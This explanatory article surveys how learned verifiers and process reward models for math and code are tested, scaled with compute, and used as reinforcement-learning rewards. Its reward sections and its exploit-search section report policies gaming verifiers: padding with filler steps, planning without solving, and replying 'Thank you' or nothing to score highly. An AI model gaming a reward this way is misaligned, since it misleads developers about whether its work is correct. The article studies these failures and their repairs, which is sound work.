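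To address this, the researchers add a balanced set. They chose 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers, had two models write solutions, and kept equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each problem. A judge that relies on the type of problem or on a model's style can then do no better than chance. A sound solution must reach the right answer, so if a judge follows the mathematics, most of the solutions it accepts should have right answers. The researchers therefore track precision on this set.

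The researchers had trained the 30-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning on the corpus, rewarding verdicts that matched the human grades. The results on the balanced set changed their view of this training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on competition proofs | 22.9% | 54.0% |
| Recall on competition proofs | 99.96% | 94.6% |
| Precision on the balanced set | 60.4% | 62.6% |
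| Recall on the balanced set | 67.4% | 17.2% |

The gain of about two points on the balanced set is within the noise. The figures imply that before training, the judge accepted about 67 of every 100 solutions with right answers and 44 of every 100 with wrong ones. After training, it accepted 17 and 10. It became much stricter but hardly better at telling the two kinds of solution apart. Some of the rejected solutions probably reached a right answer by bad reasoning, but that can't explain why precision didn't rise.

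Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications. Another of their results supports this, because stricter instructions alone achieved about as much as the training. With those instructions and no training, the same model had a precision of 57.6% on the proofs and 64.9% on the balanced set, where its recall was 15.5%.

### Changing a solution on purpose

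A developer can also edit a solution and check how the score changes. Rewording the solution should barely change the score, and breaking its logic should lower it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, had GPT-4o make thousands of such edits to ProcessBench solutions, then tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen team.

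Both passed the rewording test. When GPT-4o rephrased a solution or made it wordier, the score nearly always moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is reassuring because older reward models often preferred longer answers.

The models failed in different ways when the logic was broken. In one test, the researchers kept the solution but replaced the question with an unrelated one. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's mostly stayed high. In another, they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Qwen's score dropped by the full 1.0 for some solutions but barely changed for many others. Skywork's score fell less overall.

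Training may partly explain these results. Developers trained the Qwen model to find the first wrong step, and each step of a sound solution can look valid even when paired with the wrong question. The Skywork model estimates the chance of success, which depends directly on the question. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models may mainly detect fluent text that resembles reasoning. The edits alone don't establish this, because a model that detected only fluency would have missed both kinds of damage, and each model caught at least some. The researchers' later reinforcement learning runs give stronger grounds for concern.

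### What a search for exploits can certify

Hand-picked edits reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought of. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for weaknesses automatically. Their program edits a correct solution so that its final answer becomes wrong. If the verifier's score rises, the edit is an exploit, because the verifier now prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, and an optimizer could learn to cause this error. The program sorts edits into 25 cells, by five types and five sizes, and keeps the most damaging edit in each cell, so it finds a range of exploits instead of many versions of the strongest one.

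On 107 grade-school solutions, the search found 44 exploits against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when the solution's score was the average of its step scores, and only one when it was the minimum. Nearly all the damage came from padding. Take a solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90, and add four harmless "checking" steps that score 0.98 each. The average rises from 0.79 to 0.88, but the minimum stays at 0.40. In general, adding m steps with average score ū to k steps with average score r̄ changes the average by

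$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

The minimum isn't a complete defense. On harder problems from MATH, the search found 19 exploits against it, though the largest raised the score by only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the largest exploit against the average.

It is tempting to report that a verifier is safe because its developer has tested and fixed most of the cells. Shihab and Afrin prove that this supports a weaker claim. Suppose the developer has fixed a share ρ of the cells, so that no exploit in them gains more than ε, and that U is the largest gain still possible in the others. Then

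$$\text{average of the cells' worst gains} \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

The average falls as ρ rises, but the worst exploit can still gain U even if only one cell remains unfixed. In a simulation with 576 cells and known gains, fixing 96% of the cells left an exploit with a gain of 0.62, compared with 1 for the worst exploit before the fixes.

Bounding the worst case also requires the greatest distance r from any possible exploit to the nearest tested one, and the fastest rate L at which the gain can change with distance. The worst gain is then at most ε + Lr. Shihab and Afrin could only estimate r and L for the real verifier, so they don't present their figures for it as guarantees.

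The search still found exploits that best-of-N testing missed. In a follow-up experiment, the Qwen model had an exploit on 14.8% of the test problems, even though it picked a right solution every time in a best-of-4 test. Training it on exploits from other problems cut that share to between 3.7% and 7.4%, but those exploits were all of one padding type, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. Training on randomly chosen edits worked just as well, and with only 25 cells, trying every combination found as many weaknesses as the more elaborate search.

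### A checklist

The cheapest tests come first, because a failure in them makes the later results meaningless.

1. Run a few solutions of known quality through the test program and read the scores. Shihab and Afrin had to discard one verifier's results because their program misread every score as zero, which made exploits impossible to find.
2. Collect solutions from the policy that the verifier will grade. For each problem and each model, include equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and measure how often the human graders agree.
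3. Try a keyword rule and a small classifier on the same set. If either comes close to the verifier, rebuild the set.
4. Choose the cutoff on separate solutions. Then report accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions separately, alongside the F1.
5. Test the verifier on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step.
6. Calculate precision for the share of right solutions expected in actual use, including the hardest problems.
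7. Measure selection error on pairs from the same problem. Report best-of-N accuracy next to majority voting and the score of a perfect verifier.
8. Reword solutions, swap their questions and insert false assumptions.
9. Search for edits that make a solution wrong and raise its score, using the same rule for combining step scores as in actual use. Report the worst exploit and the types of edit tried.
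10. Repeat the tests on fresh solutions during training, since the policy's mistakes will change.

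## How accuracy grows with model size and compute, and what that costs

A developer can pay for better grading in four ways: use a larger verifier, let it write a longer critique, ask it for several verdicts on each solution, or have the policy write more solutions to choose from. These costs multiply. If one model both writes and checks the solutions, then S solutions with V critiques each take computation proportional to

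$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure cost this way. Their trained verifiers write critiques about twice as long as the solutions, so a solution with 32 critiques costs 65 times as much as an unchecked one. The cost of each token also grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the model.

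### Larger verifiers

The GenRM experiments of 2024 were an early test of how verifier accuracy changes with model size. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on grade-school problems and tested them on the harder MATH problems. Larger verifiers gave more accurate verdicts and picked more correct solutions, and GenRM beat the outcome reward model at every size. The 9-billion-parameter model came from a newer generation than the other two, so its improvement over the 7-billion-parameter model reflects more than size.

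Zhao and colleagues give a more detailed accuracy curve for GenPRM, which writes an analysis and a short program for each step. They measured its F1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, using one verdict per step and using a vote over eight verdicts.

| Parameters | One verdict | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
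| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

With eight votes, the smallest verifier beats GPT-4o, which scored 61.9, but this means little today because newer models have long superseded GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM verifier also beats a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, which scored 78.3. But GenPRM probably takes more compute to run, because it writes eight analyses and eight programs for every step, while the 72-billion-parameter model reads the solution once and writes nothing.

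The table also gives a rough guide to when to use a larger model and when to sample more votes. If critiques are equally long at every size, eight votes from the smallest model use more compute than one verdict from the 7-billion-parameter model (8 × 1.5 = 12 units, compared with 7) and score 12 points lower. Eight votes from the 7-billion-parameter model use 56 units and score 80.5, while one verdict from the largest model uses 32 and scores 77.6. So for a developer with a very small verifier, enlarging it is the better first step, and after that, adding votes becomes competitive with further enlargement.

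Better models are better graders mainly because they find more errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested weak and strong models on three sets of proofs. The models accepted nearly the same share of correct proofs but varied widely in how many flawed proofs they caught.

Mahdavi and colleagues found similar evidence in their balanced set. Before training, their 30-billion-parameter judge accepted about 67% of the solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong ones. With the same instructions, the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 50% and only 8%. The models differ in more than size, since they come from different companies and the larger one wrote almost four times as much text per judgment.

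### Longer critiques

A verifier that reasons in text can also reason for longer. Khalifa and colleagues extended ThinkPRM's thinking to up to about 32,000 tokens by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" when it had finished. On 200 olympiad-level problems from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM made better use of the extra tokens than the same base model without verifier training, whose accuracy fell after 16,000 tokens. With the extra tokens, ThinkPRM also scored 15 F1 points higher than a process reward model of the same size, which can't use them.

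The decline in the untrained model fits its behavior in ordinary use. Its accurate critiques mostly ended within 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000, so length can be a sign that a critique is inaccurate.

Several short critiques seem to be at least as effective per token as one long one. Khalifa and colleagues compared two or four separate critiques with the same number of successive rechecks, at equal token budgets. The results were similar, though separate critiques did slightly better in some cases. Huang and colleagues found a clearer difference with GPT-5-mini, whose thinking time they could adjust. Repeated checks improved verification more per token than longer thinking did. Separate checks can also run at the same time, so the user waits less.

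### Why votes saturate

In the GenRM experiments, averaging over two or more sampled critiques was more accurate than using the single most likely critique, at all three model sizes. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added critiques, up to 32. When Mahdavi and colleagues used repeated judgments to pick the best of several proofs, the gains stopped at about 32 judgments per proof.

Voting removes errors that differ from one critique to the next. Suppose each verdict is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then a majority of five is right with probability

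$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{5-k} \approx 94\%$$

and with enough votes the figure approaches 100%.

Now suppose that one solution in ten has a flaw that no critique identifies. To keep the same average of 80%, each verdict must be right about 89% of the time in the other nine cases. A majority vote of five verdicts is right almost 99% of the time in those nine cases and never in the tenth, or about 89% overall. More votes can't raise it above 90%. A developer who measures only the accuracy of single verdicts can't tell these two situations apart.

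Real judges are closer to the second situation. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, collected verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight. Using different models as judges therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging several models' scores beat the best single judge in only one case, when the combination included a judge trained on proofs from the same collection as the test.

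More votes can even make accepted solutions less reliable. Iyengar gives every solution its own probability q of passing a single check. Voting pushes each solution towards its more likely verdict, so a wrong solution with q above one half passes more often as votes increase. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong solutions that pass a majority of k checks. When the policy can supply plenty of solutions, k checks give lower precision than one check exactly when

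$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

For example, suppose right solutions pass each check 95% of the time, a third of wrong solutions pass 80% of the time, and the other wrong solutions never pass. One check accepts 95% of the right solutions and 27% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of five checks accepts 99.9% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, precision falls from 78% to 76%. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

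### Rejecting a solution when any check finds a fault

A majority vote is a poor way to find rare evidence. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw in a proof. A majority of five checks will catch it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five will catch it 83% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues likewise found that a judge often caught the mistake in at least one of its sampled judgments. When they had the model compare its own judgments of a proof and keep the best one, GPT-OSS-120B's precision on competition proofs rose from 46% to 54%, while its recall fell from 99% to 91%.

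Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which they call *pessimistic verification*: reject the proof if any check reports a fault. If each check finds a real flaw with probability d and raises a false alarm on a good proof with probability a, then n independent checks give

$$P(\text{catch a flawed proof}) = 1-(1-d)^n, \qquad P(\text{reject a good proof}) = 1-(1-a)^n$$

Both probabilities rise with n. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, five checks would reject 14% of good proofs. The rule therefore suits a verifier that raises false alarms much less often than it finds real errors.

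The simplest version checks the whole proof repeatedly. A more efficient version, progressive verification, checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. A proof with an obvious mistake needs only one check, and only proofs that pass get a close reading. Three rounds take at most seven checks.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a grader on 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. With a single check, it accepted 91.7% of the good proofs and, judging from its reported scores, caught about 66% of the flawed ones. Progressive verification raised the share of flawed proofs it caught to 81.6% but lowered the share of good proofs it accepted to 85.0%. Majority voting, tested on 300 of these solutions, changed almost nothing.

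The share of good proofs that were rejected therefore nearly doubled, from about 8% to 15%. The researchers then read some of these rejections and judged whether the reported faults were real.

| Verifier | Real, serious fault | Minor fault | No real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the stronger models, many of the supposedly good proofs that the verifier rejected contained errors that the original graders had missed, so it wrongly rejected fewer good proofs than measured. For the smallest model, 18 of 20 rejections had no basis. These samples are small, and the method's inventors judged them. They also didn't reread the flawed proofs that the verifier had accepted.

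A policy can use the reported faults to revise its proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 repeated checks of each draft, and 22 with progressive verification. Progressive verification used 985,000 tokens, about a quarter fewer than the repeated checks but nearly eight times as many as the unchecked attempt. Almost all of its gain came from two problems, and the score on another fell from 6 to 4. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses even more compute because it runs 64 checks per proof on many candidate proofs. Huang and colleagues estimate that this method can take thousands of model calls for one olympiad problem.

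### The ceiling on more solutions

The fourth way to use compute is to generate more solutions for the verifier to choose from. *Coverage*, the chance that at least one of N solutions is right, keeps growing with N, but the accuracy of the verifier's chosen answer may not.

Suppose the policy is right with probability p on each try, and the verifier accepts a share t of right solutions and f of wrong ones. The user receives one accepted solution at random, or none if the verifier rejects them all. Iyengar proves that the chance of receiving a right solution is

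$$P_N = \frac{pt}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

The fraction in front is the verifier's precision, and the rest is the chance that at least one solution is accepted. As N grows, that chance approaches 1, so accuracy approaches the verifier's precision but never exceeds it.

Suppose a policy is right one time in ten, and a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Sixteen tries include a right solution 81% of the time, but the user gets one only 48% of the time. A hundred tries almost always include a right solution, but the user's chance of getting one rises only to 50%. An exact checker has no such ceiling because it never accepts a wrong solution.

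If the user instead receives the solution with the highest score, accuracy is limited by the precision among top-scoring solutions, which can be much higher or lower than the average precision. A verifier that gives high scores to a few kinds of wrong solutions can do well when choosing among 8 solutions and badly when choosing among 1,000, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such a ceiling for programming. They had models write solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that solution with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. For some weak models, even solutions that passed the ordinary tests were less reliable than a single unchecked try from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling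 would let those models catch up.

The researchers then gave 1 point for a correct program and subtracted points for a faulty one that passed. Even when they deducted nothing for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. The early attempts solve the easy problems, so a program that first passes on the fortieth attempt usually answers a hard problem, where a pass is more likely to be false. When a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

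Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, and the models are now old. Stronger models don't remove the need for good tests, though. They write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of the ones they do write.

Accuracy curves based only on final answers also count solutions with unsound reasoning as correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading of answers with manual grading of whole solutions. The gap in measured accuracy persisted at every number of samples and was larger on harder benchmarks. Some of the apparent progress on hard problems therefore comes from correct answers with faulty derivations.

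### When to solve and when to verify

Majority voting needs no verifier, so it can use all the available computation to generate solutions. Earlier comparisons gave voting and verification the same number of solutions, which ignored the computation needed to write critiques. Measured by the number of solutions alone, a trained verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, writing 32 critiques per solution, matched voting with a quarter as many. But when Singhi and colleagues counted all the computation, the verifier needed eight times as much as voting to match it.

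They repeated the comparison with other models and problems. In each case, the same base model wrote the solutions and the critiques.

| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
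| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, not trained to verify | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, not trained to verify | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The MATH test had 128 problems, so 3.8% is about five problems and 1.7% is about two.

Verification is more accurate than voting at large budgets because voting stops improving. It leveled off at around 128 solutions, since by then the most common answer rarely changes. If that answer is wrong, sampling more solutions rarely corrects it, but a verifier can still pick out a right answer that appears only a few times. Iyengar's figures for an older Llama model show how large the gain could be. On MATH, voting stayed near 43%, while 98% of problems had at least one correct solution among the samples. The benefit was greatest on hard problems, where the trained Llama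 verifier solved up to 30% more than voting did.

How much compute verification needs before it beats voting depends on the quality of the verifier. The trained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model without verifier training. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the comparison, needed the smallest compute multiple to reach its gain. It was tested on different problems, so this only suggests that verification overtakes voting at lower compute with better models. Zhao and colleagues also found, using GenPRM on a 2023 competition, that voting was better with few tokens and verification with many. A process reward model avoids most of this trade-off because it writes no critiques.

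Once a developer has decided to verify, the budget still has to cover both solutions and critiques. For the trained Llama model, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best numbers of each as the budget C grew:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With a hundred times the compute budget, the developer should generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each.

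### Tournaments for proofs

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely match. Instead, the verifier has to choose a proof, either by grading each one separately or by comparing them with each other. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by 3.4 percentage points.

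The number of model calls differs much more. Comparing every pair of n proofs takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, while a knockout tournament, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, takes n − 1. But one bad comparison can eliminate the only correct proof. If the judge prefers the wrong proof 10% of the time, a correct proof facing only wrong ones has a 43% chance of surviving eight rounds.

Mahdavi and colleagues therefore stop the knockout early and grade the survivors repeatedly. In their largest run, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs of one problem. A knockout reduced these to 16, the model graded each survivor 32 times, and the proof with the highest average score won. Under the same assumption, a correct proof now survives the four knockout rounds 66% of the time, and the final choice no longer depends on a single comparison.

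| Method for choosing among 256 proofs | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Full knockout | 255 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 judgments each | 752 |
| 32 judgments of every proof | 8,192 |
| Every pair compared | 32,640 |

The combined method uses less compute by comparison, but it still uses a lot. On a similar set of proofs, this model's judgments averaged about 17,000 tokens, so the 512 judgments alone would take almost nine million tokens for one problem.

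On problems with numerical answers, the combination beat majority voting and matched or beat the knockout alone. It also solved every problem on the 2025 AIME, a competition for high-school students, in all eight runs. The evidence on proofs is much thinner. The researchers ran the largest version on one problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, chosen because it was at the edge of the model's ability. The method selected a correct proof half the time, while the ordinary knockout never did.

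### Planning from a small test

Iyengar's results are evidence against using any fixed rule to divide a budget. Average accuracy can be a very poor basis for planning. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might expect, since it tended to fail on the same problems.

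Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which the developer collects perhaps 8 to 64 solutions for each of a set of tasks, labels them right or wrong, and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then predicts the success of each possible mix of models, solutions and checks, and picks the best one within the budget. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the mix that proved best in hindsight. Every fixed rule, including one adapted from Singhi and colleagues' exponents, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

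SPLIT's predictions only need to put the best option first, so overestimating every option by ten points wouldn't change which one is selected. SPLIT was no better than ordinary curve fitting at forecasting coverage, or success when the user receives the highest-scoring solution. The pilot also needs trustworthy labels, so experts would still have to grade the first batch of proofs if there is no exact checker.

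## Turning verifier scores into a reinforcement learning reward

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to update the policy, which then generates the next solutions for the verifier to grade. The developer has to choose a formula for turning the scores into a reward. With the same verifier, one formula can improve a policy and another can ruin it within a few dozen training steps.

### One training step

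Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the company behind DeepSeekMath-V2. One training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of G rollouts for each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group, which gives the rollout's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

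The advantage of rollout i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a learned verifier gives four rollouts 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. The advantages are then 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, and every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. For each token of a rollout, the algorithm computes

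$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\; c\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D$$

The update raises the average of this quantity over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group. ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the rollout was generated, and c is the same ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. D estimates the KL divergence from a reference policy, and β sets the weight of that term.

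An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict the reward. Yang and colleagues explain that GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead.

Reinforcement learning can require grading millions of rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total.

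Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in a learned verifier's scores. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With an answer key, this happens whenever the policy gets a problem right every time or wrong every time. A learned verifier rarely gives exact ties, so these groups can still provide a signal, but it may be noise. Suppose four equally good solutions score 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the top solution is reinforced more strongly than the 0.9 solution was in the first group, where the scores differed by much more.

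### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for process reward models. This version normalizes each step's score with the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, because an early step affects everything that follows. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this worked better than giving each solution a single score.

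Reinforcement learning normally adds up later rewards, which suits a game in which every point counts. When the rewards are verifier scores for each step, a policy can raise its total by writing filler, because extra acceptable steps add reward without making the solution more correct. Ten filler steps that restate the problem and score 0.9 each earn 9.0, while a correct four-step solution that scores 0.95 per step earns 3.8.

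Normalization doesn't reliably fix this. If the group contains only these two attempts, the mean step score is 0.914, so each filler step counts against the solution and the correct attempt wins. If the group also contains a failed attempt with four steps at 0.2, the mean falls to 0.756 and each filler step is above average. The first token of the filler then gets an advantage of 4.9, versus 2.6 for the first token of the correct solution.

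*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in training. In one rollout, three opening steps that planned the solution got good scores and several later steps that carried it out got bad ones. Summation made the planning more probable and the solving less probable, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to around 30. Mixing in answer-key rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

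### Counting only the worst step

The repair that Cheng and colleagues propose treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step, as many developers already do when they choose among finished solutions. If step w has the lowest score, the return for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The filler now receives 0.90 and the correct solution 0.95. Extra steps can't raise the return, because adding more scores can't raise the minimum.

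In practice, the researchers leave the summing code alone and rescale the scores before they reach it:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A low temperature T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90 become about 0.004, 0.006, 0.393 and 0.006. Their sum is 0.41, close to the lowest score, 0.40.

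Cheng and colleagues trained three policies with this rule, using a process reward model built on PRM800K's human labels. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Answer key only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
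| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone roughly matched a full answer key, and reached the same accuracy on the tracked benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. Mixing the two gave the best result, 53.3, but nearly all of its lead comes from one competition, AMC 2023, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions of the same policy scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three versions are within a point of each other. The mixture probably does help, since it leads by about 2.5 points for the other two policies even without AMC 2023.

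Taking the minimum step score also has a weakness. A solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score, so the policy can gain by leaving steps out. In the run with step scores alone, accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while the reward rose, because the policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without the steps that follow, so it gave these openings high scores even though the solution ended there. The same failure occurred in every run that used only step scores. Adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems usually made training much more stable. One such run, with doubled step rewards, still collapsed at training step 365, a few training steps after the answer check began accepting long, highly repetitive responses.

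### Rewarding progress

Another repair changes what a step score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change that a step makes to the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Q^μ is the probability that a model μ, the "prover", reaches the right answer when it continues from a given point in the solution. A filler step leaves this probability unchanged, so it gets zero reward no matter how many times the policy repeats it. GenPRM's labels also compare the probabilities before and after a step, but as a ratio.

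The prover should not be the policy itself. A policy-gradient algorithm already accounts for which steps raise the policy's own chance of success, so adding that information again leaves the update essentially unchanged. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after almost any step, good or bad. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one. If the prover is the same policy with K tries and succeeds when any try does, its success rate is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the policy's success rate after that step. This gives 1 − 0.7^K after the good step and 1 − 0.9^K after the bad one.

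| Tries (K) | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Four tries separate the two steps best. Setlur and colleagues also found that four tries worked better than two or 32 in experiments on searching for solutions. When they used a strong prover's probability of success as the reward, instead of the change in that probability, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. This is the filler problem again, because a strong prover nearly always succeeds after a restatement.

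The full credit for a step is Q^π + αA^μ, where Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is the step's progress measured under the prover μ, and α sets the weight of progress. In reinforcement learning with policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters, training with this credit raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier attempts with automatically labeled process reward models had gained only 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed it.

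Part of the gain comes from failed solutions, where an outcome reward pushes down every step equally but the progress term can still reinforce a good opening. However, the term measures progress towards the right answer, and Setlur and colleagues argue that even an incorrect step can deserve credit if it helps the policy find that answer. The method therefore doesn't protect against the solution that divides x² = 3x by x and still gets the sum of the roots right.

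### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding a change instead of a level goes back to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999 on *potential-based shaping*. The developer picks any function Φ that rates a partial solution and adds a bonus to each step:

$$F_h = \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h), \qquad \sum_{h} F_h = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

In the sum, every intermediate rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last ratings remain. If Φ is zero for every finished solution, the total bonus is −Φ(s_start). This depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every attempt at it and can't change which policy earns the highest average reward.

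Suppose Φ, taken from the process reward model, is 0.5 for the bare problem. The first of the ten filler steps earns +0.4, the other nine earn 0, and the end of the attempt earns −0.9, for a total of −0.5. The correct solution earns +0.45, three zeros and −0.95, which also total −0.5. Adding an outcome reward of 0 for the filler and 1 for the correct solution brings the totals to −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier can be badly wrong about individual steps without changing this difference of 1.

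The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. If GRPO receives one total per rollout, the bonus is the same across the group and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean, so shaping can help only where steps get separate credit. Shaping also preserves whatever the outcome reward favors, including answers reached by bad reasoning. The method of Setlur and colleagues departs from strict shaping by crediting each step with its own progress and ignoring the bonuses or penalties that later steps would bring. This gives the policy more guidance but loses the guarantee. A step that helps the prover can earn a bonus even if the policy tends to go wrong after it.

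### Paying for good steps only when the result passes

For programming, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, combine a learned score for the reasoning with ordinary tests:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

In Consistency-Gated GRPO, R_out is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. R_proc scores the reasoning between 0 and 1 and counts only if the program passes.

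When the three reward terms were simply added, without the gate, the reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's programs stopped improving. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate, which counts the reasoning score only when a program passes every test. Even under simple addition, a failing program can't outscore a passing one, because the reasoning score never exceeds 1. The problem probably starts on hard problems where every rollout fails. The reasoning score then determines all the advantages, and the policy learns to raise that score instead of writing better programs. With the gate, the reasoning score adds nothing to the reward for these rollouts.

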